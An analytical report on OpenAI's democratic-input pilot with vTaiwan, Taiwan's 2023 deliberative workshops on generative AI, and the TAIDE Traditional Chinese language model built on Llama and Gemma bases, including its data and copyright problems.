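Devine and colleagues conclude that the public agrees on a good deal about AI but that the agreement may break down over narrower decisions. Dhar had noticed something similar when he tried Polis inside OpenAI. He told Tang that nearly everyone accepts a statement as general as "the sky is blue", but that people disagree over details. The international group's consensus was often on general statements. For instance, its members agreed by 77 votes to 3 on the need to educate people about the benefits and limits of generative AI. Only 46 to 87 of the group's 528 members voted for or against each of the six statements that Devine and colleagues picked out as examples of high consensus.

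However, the narrower question may not be the only reason for the gap between the international and youth groups, since they also consisted of different people. The Taiwanese group answered the same question as the youth group and agreed far more often. Its members shared a country, and some of them also met in person. The youth discussion lasted two days, much less than the three weeks Tang had recommended.

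The young participants voted 195 to 74 against the idea that ChatGPT should follow the laws of a country that does not respect human rights, and 207 to 55 against giving different answers on women's rights for different countries. But they agreed, by 144 to 106, that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions. They seem to have accepted local variation as long as it did not take away anyone's rights.

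About 40 people met in Taiwan after the online stage. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, but they argued over who should. Most also wanted users to be able to switch between versions of an answer, but they disagreed about whether a model should adapt its answers to the place where it is used at all.

To test whether a language model could write the summaries, the team gave the youth discussion to Claude, Anthropic's model, and reported that the result closely matched its own analysts' summary. But the vote counts in Claude's summary cannot be right, at least as totals. Claude sorted the statements into three themes with a combined 203 votes of disagreement, but the statement about women's rights alone received 207. The description of the themes may still be sound, but Devine and colleagues propose using such summaries to inform decision-makers, and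 these figures would have misled a ministry that relied on them.

Devine and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no decision-maker at the end of the process and that only the Taiwanese group met face to face. They say they would have needed much longer to find out whether one deliberation could usefully feed another, the idea the pilot was named after. The question for the deep dive did not come from the participants, and it appears almost word for word in the list that OpenAI had given to applicants. Devine and colleagues mainly recommend connecting deliberations to power. They suggest that a future pilot should concern one concrete decision by a company and give participants a limited share in making it.

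Taiwan contributed more to the method than to the results. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui* (late 2023), Cui, a vTaiwan member and co-author of the report, explained that the data analysed with Talk to the City came from the international group. Chatham House had done most of that work. The Taiwanese discussion takes up one line of statistics and a short table in the report.

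### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) drew lessons from the ten teams. It mentioned Recursive Public twice, as one of three processes designed to find proposals that polarised groups would all support, and as one of two whose participants were interested in using AI in democracy but wary of how much power to give it. OpenAI reported no change to a model or policy as a result. It announced a new "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for "collecting and encoding public input on model behavior".

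In August 2025 OpenAI announced in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it would amend its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, after a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers and a model drafted amendments to address the disagreements. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

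OpenAI attributes these amendments to the survey. The 2023 teams may have had an indirect influence, since the Collective Alignment team grew out of their programme and one researcher, Tyna Eloundou, worked on the original call, the 2024 update and the survey. But OpenAI has not traced any rule to Recursive Public in either account. The survey also fell short of the company's 2023 definition of a democratic process, because participants did not discuss anything with each other or vote on the amendments. Its one advantage over the pilot was that some of the rules changed. OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

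### OpenAI's two uses of "democratic"

When it launched the grants in 2023, OpenAI said of the rules for AI that "No single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions". By July 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was making a different argument. In a Washington Post opinion article, he described a contest in which "democratic AI" had to prevail over "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition".

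In May 2025 the company turned this into OpenAI for Countries, its data-centre programme for friendly governments. Under its terms, partner governments would also invest in data centres in the United States, and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". A month later OpenAI (2025) contrasted democratic AI with the "autocratic version" that it said China was advancing. Journalists were sceptical. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI be ‘democratic’?* noted that it was not yet clear what "democratic AI" meant, and Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world* found that the plan contained much rhetoric and few details.

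The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* nevertheless described the programme as "rooted in democratic values". The phrase makes sense as a claim about the technology's American origin, but it is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own democratic principles, which include stopping governments from using AI to amass control.

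Altman still contrasts democracies with authoritarians when he appears before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. OpenAI also still seeks public input, now under the name of collective alignment. The August 2025 post opens with a sentence much like the one from 2023, but it says that no "single person or institution" should decide how AI behaves and no longer mentions countries. The omission may be accidental, but it fits the change in policy.

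Both uses involve the question that the pilot put to its youth and Taiwanese groups, which was how far AI should adapt to a country's language and culture. Young participants were divided, and people in Taiwan wanted users to be able to switch the adaptation. Through OpenAI for Countries, the company now negotiates with partner governments and offers them a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. It published principles for this adaptation in February 2026.

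### Which facts about Taiwan people repeat

Accounts of Taiwan's example usually describe the Uber consultation, Polis and the idea of rough consensus, but cover much less of what happened afterwards. In a 2023 profile of Tang, TIME said that the government had incorporated the public's recommendations on Uber into policy. This is true of the lesser points, but TIME left out that the transport ministry decided the main one itself and that fines followed. TIME also quoted Tang's view that alignment assemblies let "the people themselves" decide how AI behaves, without asking who would have to act on the assemblies' conclusions.

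Devine and colleagues describe the weaknesses of their own pilot well, but they are generous to vTaiwan. They write that the pilot lacked the firm final decision that the Taiwanese parliament "classically" provides. The parliament never committed to making such decisions. OpenAI has written very little about Taiwan's record. In the code repository for the grants, OpenAI (2023) described the project only as using "an adapted vTaiwan methodology".

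Some of these omissions go back to Tang. Zaremba had asked for a list of cases in which the process had worked and cases in which it had not. Tang answered that "this process always works" and that the difficulty was whether stakeholders accepted the result as legitimate. Tang did say that a host who ignored the results would cause a crisis of legitimacy, but did not mention the abandoned bill on online alcohol sales. Tang also told OpenAI that 10,000 people who voted identically would merge into a single point on the Polis map and so could not drown out a minority. This is only partly right, because Polis counts individual votes within each group, so a large bloc could still dominate the group it joined.

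The sources also overlap. Tang advised OpenAI and began the Taiwanese assemblies with the Collective Intelligence Project, which was working with OpenAI on public input. Tang was also writing a book, *Plurality*, with Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. Two vTaiwan members helped write the pilot report. *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides that vTaiwan members presented in December 2023, lists "Democratic input to AI" among vTaiwan's topics, together with UberX and Airbnb. The pilot had drawn on vTaiwan's reputation and was now part of its record. This is not improper, since the people who did the work know it best, but someone who comes across Taiwan's example in several of these places may be reading the same account each time.

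OpenAI uses "democratic" in two senses and has cited Taiwan for only one of them. It funded vTaiwan as an example of public input, but neither the announcement of OpenAI for Countries nor OpenAI's companion note on security mentions Taiwan. OpenAI for Countries also did not fit well with what Tang wanted. In the autumn of 2023 Tang described a community holding an assembly and then tuning its own local model to the result, and asked why OpenAI was not releasing smaller models that people could modify. Hairston said he would have to find out. The programme instead offers governments a customised product, and OpenAI still controls who can access the underlying models.

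There is still a good case for citing Taiwan. Few other governments have tried this, and an imperfect example can persuade people that it is possible. Zaremba and Dhar got specific advice that they could not have got from a theory of deliberation, such as how to write opening statements so that every side sees its own view among them. The citations have also helped Taiwan by giving its digital minister a chance to press a leading laboratory about languages it had neglected.

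However, OpenAI spent only $1 million in total on the ten grants and committed itself to nothing, yet the grants associated the company with years of unpaid work by volunteers in Taipei. OpenAI itself listed "participation washing" among the dangers, and VentureBeat asked whether the programme was more than public relations. Wendy Hsueh, who took part in the late-2023 conversation with Tang and Cui, went further, saying that a public discussion is invalid if it does not link back to government policy.

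OpenAI could have answered much of this criticism by taking Tang's advice and publishing a reply to each of the ten statements with the broadest support. This would have taken little effort, and the company could still have rejected all ten. Instead, it published general lessons in its January 2024 update. The critics are right about OpenAI, but their complaint applies less to the volunteers, who had asked for the next pilot to be tied to a real decision.

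## The Taipei and Tainan workshops of 2023

Taiwan's digital ministry held its own deliberation on AI in the summer of 2023. The OpenAI pilot had no decision-maker to act on its results, but the ministry could at least change its own rules afterwards. It ran an online poll on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), then held two all-day workshops called "Democratizing AI Futures", in Taipei on 26 August and in the southern city of Tainan on 2 September.

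### A contest and a national policy

The Ministry of Digital Affairs and the Collective Intelligence Project had begun the alignment assemblies in March 2023 at the Summit for Democracy, an international meeting, and the ministry became an official partner on 25 May. Divya Siddarth, a former social scientist at Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind, had founded the Project in August 2022, according to the ministry (2023). The cabinet was already drafting a basic law on AI, and the ministry hoped the assemblies would give policymakers and developers useful information.

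The Collective Intelligence Project gave each assembly a core question. Taiwan's was how "the Ideathon, and Taiwan's governmental policy more broadly" should respond to generative AI. The Ideathon is a contest for ideas about life in 2040, which the ministry started in 2022. It attracted more than 2,000 entries in 2023, according to PR Newswire's *Winners Announced at the 2023 Ideathon Hosted by Taiwan* (2023). The contest influenced both who came to the workshops and what they talked about. The Project promised that the results would "directly structure the Ideathon" and enter policy over the next year.

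In a cchange.xyz interview, *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*, Huang said the Project's team was too small to run every assembly itself. In Taiwan the ministry commissioned the Center for Innovative Democracy and Sustainability at National Chengchi University, which had previously worked on subjects such as where to store nuclear waste. The centre designed the workshops, led the discussions and drafted the official report, so the most detailed assessment of the workshops comes from the people who ran them.

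### The online poll

The ministry has its own Polis site, polis.tw. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes there on 126 statements about generative AI. On average, each participant voted on about 21 statements, or one in six. Polis sorted 260 of the participants into three groups, presumably leaving out people who had voted on very few statements. The organisers described one group as valuing contact between people, another as neutral and the third as optimistic about AI tools.

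| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should label its sources | 95% | not given | 145 |
| Civil servants need training before they use AI in their work | 92% | not given | 166 |
| Rules for AI should take account of different cultures, not one country's view | 88% | not given | 171 |
| AI works should have a separate prize | 66% | 15% | 48 |
| Things that people make mean more than things that AI makes | 60% | 20% | 163 |
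| The government's use of AI is trustworthy | 36% | 35% | 48 |

These figures come from the Chinese text in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, a working draft of the official report. The published English version contains two serious errors. It almost reverses the statement about things that people make, and it puts disagreement with the last statement at 5 per cent instead of 35. A reader of the English would think that hardly anyone distrusted the government's use of AI, but the few people who voted on the question were evenly split.

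The organisers concluded that most participants welcomed generative AI but wanted controls in some areas, and they limited this claim to the people who had voted. They then used the poll to set the agenda for the workshops. In the Uber case, Tang had opened the meeting with the points on which the groups agreed. Here the organisers looked mainly at the statements that divided people, together with news and research, and settled on six themes:

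- the government's internal use of AI
- regulation and supervision
- identifying AI-generated and false information
- open data
- intellectual property
- education and human thinking

None of the ten divisive statements the organisers list is about regulation, so that theme probably came from the news and research rather than from the poll.

### The play and the tables

Each workshop opened with a short play by the centre's staff. In the first story, an office worker finds a design contest with a prize and only ten hours left to enter. He uses generative AI to make an entry in under six. A reviewer recognises that AI made it, finds that it uses parts of other people's pictures without credit, and asks the contest to disqualify him. In the second story, set in a school, a student writes software that makes a teacher look like the actress Lin Chi-ling. A bored classmate uses it to make a picture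 of the student crying. The student's parent sees the picture and complains angrily to the dean, who is using AI to write official documents.

The play gave people with no technical background something specific to argue about, and it touched on most of the six themes. Its first story, about whether a contest should accept AI work, was close to the ministry's own problem with the Ideathon.

Participants then sat at six tables, one for each theme. The organisers planned for ten people at each: six from interested communities, two experts and two facilitators. Experts went to the table that matched their field, and the organisers assigned the other participants more or less at random.

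In the first round, participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI, then discussed its effects on individuals, communities with a stake in it, society and national government. Each table then reported to the whole room. The second round asked what the government and the public could do about the problems. Facilitators sorted the proposals into laws and rules, strategies and plans, and contests, so officials could match each proposal to a stage of policymaking. The facilitators wrote keywords on large sheets of paper as people spoke and drew up each table's suggestions at the end.

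### What the participants recommended

Participants at both workshops wanted people to be able to find out where AI-generated content comes from. Most of the Taipei tables thought that AI systems' sources should be traceable, and they wanted the government to advise companies and users on how to do this. Tainan participants went further and proposed compulsory marking. Finished works would carry an identification code, a "seed code" or a label disclosing the use of AI, and the government or a network of volunteers would check them. A seed is the number an image generator starts from. Anyone with the seed, the model and the instructions can usually reproduce the image, so the seed is useful evidence.

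The organisers' briefings had already pointed participants towards this recommendation. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' official report, *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, the briefing for the table on open data stated that AI systems must be safe, transparent and traceable. The briefing on identifying information warned that false information spreads more easily when it is hard to trace. The poll suggests that participants might well have reached the same view on their own, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if the briefings had been neutral.

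The official report mostly describes opinion by counting tables. Each workshop had six, so "most" could mean only four. A few Taipei tables thought tracing was completely unnecessary, but the organisers do not give those tables' reasons. This omission is strange because the organisers defend deliberation by arguing that majority voting can leave minorities unheard.

Most participants wanted national rules clear enough for researchers and companies to innovate without fear of breaking the law. They also thought the people affected should have a right to comment on where the limits lie. Those in Taipei suggested regular public hearings, and committees within companies to review their use of AI. Participants expected AI to strengthen some industries, such as information technology, while others, such as design and translation, would need help to adapt. They asked the state and professional communities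 to provide training, and wanted schools and public courses to teach people how to judge whether information is accurate.

The Taipei workshop also asked whether the labour saved by AI would benefit workers or employers. The organisers repeated the question in their overall conclusions, but neither workshop made a proposal to address it, for example on wages or working hours. Training may help workers keep their jobs, but it doesn't determine who gets the gains. This was the most political question the workshops raised, and people could have discussed it without knowing how a language model works.

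### How the two cities differed

National Chengchi University's *International College of Innovation Participates in 'Democratizing AI Futures' Social Dialogue* (2023) describes an attempt to compare the two discussions. Owen Lu, an assistant professor, and Tiffany Hsu, an undergraduate, used software to transcribe and summarise the notes. They found that participants in Taipei talked mostly about the ethical problems of AI, while those in Tainan talked more about practical uses and whether the law could keep up.

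The recommendations partly support this. Participants in Taipei worried about preserving human warmth and creativity, and preferred official guidance and self-regulation by companies. Those in Tainan were more interested in upgrading industry and in compulsory marks, and suggested that companies provide databases for the government to keep on record. For contests, participants at most Taipei tables saw no need for separate AI and non-AI categories if entrants described how they made their work or how much of it came from AI. Tainan participants wanted categories based on whether entrants had used AI, or how much.

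This contrast may not reflect a difference between the capital and an industrial city in the south. The two workshops had only 95 participants in total, most of them volunteers, and a different mix of people at two or three tables could have produced the same result. The Tainan workshop also ended with a plea not to neglect humanistic values, which sounds more like the discussion in Taipei.

### Who came

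Of the 95 participants, 61.1 per cent were men, about 40 per cent were between 18 and 29, and more than 87 per cent were under 50. Over 60 per cent worked in digital technology or design. About 42 per cent came from schools or government think tanks, 41 per cent from companies or civil society groups, and 17 per cent from the government itself. A retired farmer or a factory worker in his fifties would have been unusual there, although the workshops covered retraining and the future of work, which matter a great deal to such people.

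This was mainly because of how the organisers recruited. Most participants had entered the Ideathon and then volunteered for a workshop, and the rest were experts the organisers had invited. Tang has said instead that the ministry spent a month asking people online how they felt about generative AI, then invited those who had raised very good points. This may be true of some participants, since the official report mentions polis.tw users among them. But Tang's account suggests that participants were chosen on merit, when most were there because they had entered a contest.

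Tang also told a foreign audience, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, that Taiwan had "replicated" the assembly that the Project ran with OpenAI and had added the two workshops. The American assembly surveyed 1,000 people, while Taiwan's poll had 403 self-selected voters. The face-to-face discussion improved on a survey because participants could hear one another's reasons and change their minds, but it reached only 95 people.

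### The organisers' assessment

The organisers' statements about how well the participants represented the public are hard to reconcile. In their summary of the results, they write that the participating individuals and groups are "sufficient to serve as the legitimate foundation and primary reference for national governance", and that they represent the public and reflect professional opinion from every part of society. In the limitations section, however, they say that the participants came from specific target groups and that designers were heavily over-represented. They recommend paying more attention to representativeness if the ministry holds further discussions.

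The second judgement is the better one. The organisers argue that the right mix of participants depends on the purpose of the event. Their mix suited one aim, which was to revise the Ideathon's rules for an age of generative AI, because former entrants are good people to ask about that. But former entrants had no comparable claim to speak for the country on regulation or employment. The Chinese text describes the format as an open focus group with a specific public, a phrase the English version omits. A ministry can use focus groups to learn what some people think and why, but they are not normally a source of legitimacy.

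The organisers are also inconsistent about what the participants knew. When they explain the design, they say that most participants had professional or practical insight into AI. But in the limitations section they write that most people do not fully understand the practical limits of AI, that some opinions at the tables came from imagination, and that citizens' consensus cannot settle the problems AI raises. They would rather have people with training or direct experience discuss a single topic or occupation in depth.

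If this were right, it would be an argument against most public deliberation on AI, including the alignment assemblies. It seems right about some questions, such as whether a checker can reliably detect an AI-generated image. It is much less convincing about questions that depend on people's values and interests, such as whether a contest should admit such images or who should benefit from saved labour. The workshops' design may be partly at fault, since each tried to cover six large themes in a single day.

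The organisers are most cautious about the workshops' influence. They say that only the civil service can carry out the recommendations, that participants rarely have the energy to follow what happens afterwards, and that nobody can guarantee during the event that it will affect policy. This is true, but the ministry could have promised to reply to the most popular statements, as Tang had advised OpenAI to do that spring. The organisers list seven statements that at least 87 per cent of voters supported, and the official report contains no reply to any of them. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, the workshops were at level 1, like vTaiwan.

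### What reached policy

The next Ideathon is the easiest place to look for an effect of the workshops, because the Project had promised one there and the ministry controls the contest. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第三屆點子松徵件辦法* (2024), the rules for the third contest, set the theme of integrating humans and machines in 2040. This fits the workshops' subject, though a digital ministry might easily have chosen it in 2024 without any advice. Entrants had to submit a title and up to 500 Chinese characters of text, and could add a file and a video. The list of materials has no separate item for the production record that most Taipei tables wanted, although the rules could require a declaration without listing it separately. The contest drew 3,215 entries, but that number isn't evidence of whether the workshops had changed it.

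The evidence on government use of AI is also mixed. Wu Tsung-tsong, then head of the science council, attended the Tainan workshop and praised the ministry for consulting citizens. After the workshops, the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced in *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* that it would work with a council think tank on rules and training for officials. Of those who voted on the poll's statement about training, 92 per cent had supported it. But the cabinet had already published guidelines on how its agencies could use generative AI, and the ministry displayed exhibits at the workshops that complied with them, including one that turned participants' selfies into scenes from the future. The guidelines therefore cannot owe much to the discussions, and the official report does not return to the plan for training.

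To keep the discussion going, the organisers advised the ministry to regularly interview the participants with practical experience and to hold smaller meetings for particular occupations. The ministry's next large exercise was instead an online assembly in March 2024, with many more people. Tang had also promised at the workshops to use the discussions to adjust a language model, which Tang later identified as TAIDE.

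## TAIDE: a Taiwanese language model built on American base models

The science council began TAIDE in April 2023, four months before the workshops at which Tang promised to adjust a model in line with the discussions. Its main concern at that point was language. Taiwanese people were starting to use chatbots trained on very little Taiwanese writing, and the council wanted a model that knew Taiwan's vocabulary and institutions. Its researchers took base models published by Meta and later Google and trained them further on local text. People in Taiwan still disagree about whether the result counts as sovereign AI.

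### The shortage of Traditional Chinese text

Companies rarely disclose how much of their training text is in each language, so most figures for Traditional Chinese are estimates. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates officials, reported on language models in April 2025. The science council estimated for that report that Simplified Chinese made up no more than 2 per cent of the data in OpenAI's models and Traditional Chinese less than 0.1 per cent. Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at the national academy, Academia Sinica, who helped lead TAIDE, told the same inquiry that about 2 per cent of the text was Chinese and that Taiwan's share was 1 per cent of that. Chang Chau-lyan, who heads the National Center for High-performance Computing, says in Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026) that 90 per cent of the Chinese text in mainstream models comes from China. On these estimates, the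 models' training data contains between 9 and 99 times as much mainland text as Taiwanese text.

Taiwan's smaller population is only part of the reason. Much Taiwanese writing is on forums such as PTT and Dcard, and Lee complained to the Taipei Times in 2023 that a lot of it was gibberish, short-lived slang and quarrels. Developers would have to pay people to clean it. Publishers own most of the better writing, so developers who want to respect copyright have to ask each publisher for permission.

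Developers in Taiwan have therefore tended to handle mainland text in one of two ways, Eric Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, told the newspaper. Some exclude it, which can leave a model with too little to learn from and make it more likely to invent facts. Others use software to convert Simplified characters into Traditional ones, which is cheap but changes only the script. For example, mainland writers call a video *shipin* and Taiwanese writers call it *yingpian*, but a converted text still uses *shipin*. Liu Yu-cheng, a sociologist at Soochow University, made this point to Chen (陳, 2023) in *AI的價值觀*. Conversion also leaves a text's facts and political assumptions unchanged.

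### The withdrawal of CKIP-Llama-2-7b

The danger became public in October 2023. On Friday 6 October, a researcher in CKIP, Academia Sinica's Chinese language-processing group, put a trial language model online and invited the public to test it. He had adapted it from Meta's Llama 2 to handle Traditional Chinese better, for tasks such as analysing people and events of the Ming and Qing dynasties.

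When testers asked about the present instead, the chatbot gave National Day as 1 October, the People's Republic's date, rather than Taiwan's 10 October. It named Xi Jinping as the country's leader and the mainland's "March of the Volunteers" as the national anthem. It also described itself as Chinese and said it was created by Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023). Academia Sinica withdrew it on 9 October. By then China's state-run Global Times had covered the story in *Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023).

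Academia Sinica's statement largely explains the answers. According to the statement, as reported in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023), the researcher had mostly used Traditional Chinese Wikipedia, abstracts of Taiwanese theses and material from the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist project, a mainland collection of sample questions and answers. Most importantly, the academy's president, James Liao, said the researcher had simply converted Simplified text into Traditional.

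The researcher himself said that the questions fell outside what he had designed the model for, and that generative AI is prone to "hallucinations", but random errors would not all have favoured Beijing. Lee blamed mainland web pages in Llama 2's training data. These are also unlikely to be the main cause, since Meta reported that Chinese of both kinds made up only 0.13 per cent of Llama 2's pretraining text. Ordinary web pages would also hardly teach a model to name two Shanghai institutions as its makers, whereas sample dialogues easily could, because they often include a question about who made the chatbot. The researcher had also drawn on Atom-7b, a Chinese-language derivative of Llama 2, which may have contributed.

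Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) describes a second data set, dolly-15K, as mainland Chinese, but the American company Databricks made it. This mistake does not affect the main explanation.

Fan Yun, a legislator from the ruling party, called the affair "cognitive warfare", and Sean Liao of the KMT worried that data was being smuggled into Taiwan's systems. There is no sign that anyone planted data. The researcher, who had a small team and little money, chose public data sets himself, and Academia Sinica stressed that the project had no connection with TAIDE. Even so, the incident gave TAIDE's supporters a new argument based on national security. One social entrepreneur wanted the government to count spending on data sets of local vocabulary as defence spending.

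### How the researchers trained TAIDE

Tang said in 2023 that TAIDE would build on foreign open models such as Bloom, which began in France, and Meta's LLaMA. The team chose Llama 2 as the base for the first model it released for commercial use.

The TAIDE team first enlarged the vocabulary of Llama 2, which had 32,000 tokens, few of them Chinese characters. The software splits each missing character into three tokens, one for each byte used to store it, so a sentence of 100 characters, 40 of them missing, would take up 180 tokens (60 + 3 × 40). The extra tokens slow the model down and leave it less room for long documents. The team added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words, according to *TAIDE*, a project page by Li, a contributor. The same sentence would then need at most 100 tokens, and fewer if some of the new entries covered whole words.

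A new entry has no learned meaning, so the model has to see it used many times. The team did this by continued pretraining, and Li gives the amounts:

| | Version on Llama 2 | Version on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese text | 41.44 billion tokens | 43 billion tokens |
| Time on Nvidia H100 chips | 1,532 chip-hours | 2,336 chip-hours |

TAIDE's two runs were short. Lee said in Focus Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted* (2024) that Meta had used 24,000 H100s for Llama 3 and that "we only have 72". With all 72 running at once, the longer run would have taken about 32 hours.

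Meta has said that it pretrained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. TAIDE's training text was therefore about 2 per cent of the size of Llama 2's and 0.3 per cent of Llama 3's. But if Meta's figure of 0.13 per cent for Chinese is right, Llama 2 was trained on fewer than three billion tokens of Chinese, and the TAIDE team added roughly sixteen times as much. The comparison is rough because the vocabularies differ, but it suggests that Taiwanese text could dominate how the first TAIDE wrote Chinese, while most of its general knowledge still came from Meta's English text. The balance is harder to judge for later versions, whose base models were trained on a wider range of text.

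The team then fine-tuned the models, concentrating on five office tasks: writing articles, writing letters, summarising, and translating from Chinese to English and from English to Chinese. NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024), the computing centre's own summary, reports that the models could also hold a conversation over several turns and avoid inappropriate responses.

### Finding text that the team could use

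According to Li's page, the team used only licensed data, but this can apply only to the text the team added, because Meta had chosen Llama's pretraining text without consulting anyone in Taiwan. The team went to a lot of trouble to gather its own text, from sources including the Central News Agency, the Public Television Service, government agencies, legislative databases, online dictionaries and the Taiwan Cultural Memory Bank, a state archive of local history. Taiwan Panorama, a government magazine, also supplied text, so its favorable account of TAIDE is not entirely independent.

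The government helped less than might be expected, given that it wanted the model. The Control Yuan found that the team had obtained 58 data sets from public bodies, 13 of them periodicals, by approaching the bodies one at a time. Only two of the 58, a finance ministry glossary and a list of sights in Tainan, were available in full on the government's open-data platform. After a meeting in August 2023, the digital ministry offered the team about 1,700 data sets. The team used none of them, and the ministry did not know this until the investigators asked. Most open government data consists of statistics and lists rather than the prose needed to train a language model.

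The team also could not copy government websites freely. The ministry checked 186 and found only four with all copyright waived, three of which belonged to the ministry and its agencies. The others allowed use on various conditions or had unclear terms. Sometimes an agency did not own its pages because a contractor had written them and sold only the right to display them. The public Central News Agency asked for a fee, while ETtoday, a private news site, provided its text for free.

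The digital ministry replied that its platform existed to list whatever data agencies chose to open, not to collect data for a particular customer. This is a fair description of the platform, but the ministry's founding law also makes it responsible for data governance. The investigators faulted both the ministry and the cabinet. They compared the government's handling of data to the late Ming dynasty's supply system as the historian Ray Huang described it, with countless short transport routes and nobody in charge of the whole.

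### Copyright and the national corpus

The team asked for permission so often because the law was unclear. In June 2023 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office advised that training a model on protected works involves copying them, so a developer would need the owner's consent unless the copying was fair use, which only a court could decide, case by case. Japan's copyright law gives developers more freedom, and several Taiwanese lawyers told the office that Taiwan should legislate too. One of them, Lai Wen-chih, warned that if the rules were too strict for local developers, Taiwanese writing would lose influence until nobody wanted to train on it, even for free. Another suggestion was a compulsory licence, which would let developers use any work if they paid into a fund for authors.

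The Ministry of Digital Affairs has since tried to solve the part of the problem that the state controls. Its *Taiwan AI Training Corpus* describes a collection of government text from more than 200 agencies, including the Council of Indigenous Peoples and the Hakka Affairs Council, under a standard licence. Developers must name the source and label the material they generate as AI-made, according to Mashdigi's *The department of data science and technology has launched the beta version*. They must also ensure that the results are not "substantially similar" to the originals.

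The corpus opened with 600 million tokens, about 1.4 per cent of what the TAIDE team used for the Llama 3 version, which is too little to pretrain a model on alone. Academia Sinica has added more than 6.2 million tokens of research and popular science writing, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Partners with Academia Sinica to Release High-Quality Research Corpora*. Amounts like these are better suited to teaching a model particular facts and a good style late in training, when a small quantity of careful text can have a visible effect. The main benefit may be legal, because developers who need a government text covered by the licence no longer have to repeat the team's negotiations.

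The copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin (章忠信, 2025), in *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能*, would go further. He notes that Taiwan's Copyright Act leaves the texts of laws, court judgments and official documents free for anyone to use. For other government publications, he proposes that officials check who owns the rights when an agency applies for a publication number, while people still remember. This would take little work and would deal with the cases where an agency has paid for a text but cannot license it.

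### From Llama to Gemma

TAIDE has switched to newer base models as American companies released them. The download figures come from TAIDE's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and cover roughly the month before June 2026.

| Released | Base model | Size (parameters) | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 2 (Meta) | 7 billion | 700 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | 8 billion | 765 |
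| February 2025 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 billion | 1,290 |
| August 2025 | Gemma 3 (Google) | 12 billion | 331 |
| February 2026 | Gemma 3 (Google) | 12 billion | 1,030 |

The team also released a version with 13 billion parameters for research use only. All these models are small enough for a school or hospital to run on its own machine, but their size limits what they can do.

The Llama 3 version of TAIDE came out within two weeks of Meta's release of the base model. AI Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system set to benefit all sectors* (2024) reported the upgrade. On 24 July 2024, the day after Meta published Llama 3.1, a user of the Hugging Face page asked whether there would be a TAIDE version (asd223100, in *有機會出LLAMA 3.1的版本嗎*). That version took more than six months to appear. Its main improvement was that it could take in about 131,000 tokens at once instead of 8,000. For the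 latest version, the team says it trained Gemma 3 on more Taiwanese material to improve its knowledge of local history and geography and to make its Chinese sound less like a translation.

TAIDE has not carried out some of its other plans so far. Its slides from 2024 describe versions built on two much larger models, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x22B from the French company Mistral, and a version that could recognise Taiwanese plants and food in photographs. TAIDE's public releases since then have not exceeded 12 billion parameters. Staffing is probably one reason. The project had six full-time engineers in its first phase and two in its second, and part-time university researchers did most of the remaining work. Hou Yi-hsiu, then at the Taiwan AI Academy and later deputy digital minister, said in February 2025 that AI could not be funded one year and not the next. According to Chuang's *NSTC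 forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development*, by the spring of 2026 the science council had overcome its doubts about TAIDE and set up a task force for a new foundation model that would handle more than text.

Private developers in Taiwan have worked in much the same way. MediaTek, a chip designer, built its first Breeze model on a Mistral model, and the researchers behind Llama-3-Taiwan-70B started from the largest Llama 3. Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai unveils new traditional Chinese language AI model* (2025) reported that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, trained its FoxBrain model in four weeks on 120 H100 chips with Nvidia's help. If the chips ran throughout, Foxconn used about 35 times as much computing as the state did for TAIDE's Llama 3 version. Foxconn said that FoxBrain beat Meta's comparable models at mathematics and was slightly behind a model from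 the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### What TAIDE cost

The published budget is hard to believe. When the council showed its first results in June 2023, the Taipei Times put the programme's budget at NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion (US$65 million to US$98 million), a lot for a project with six full-time engineers. The final training runs cannot account for it. Even at US$5 an hour per chip, training the Llama 3 version would have cost less than US$12,000, not counting failed attempts and experiments.

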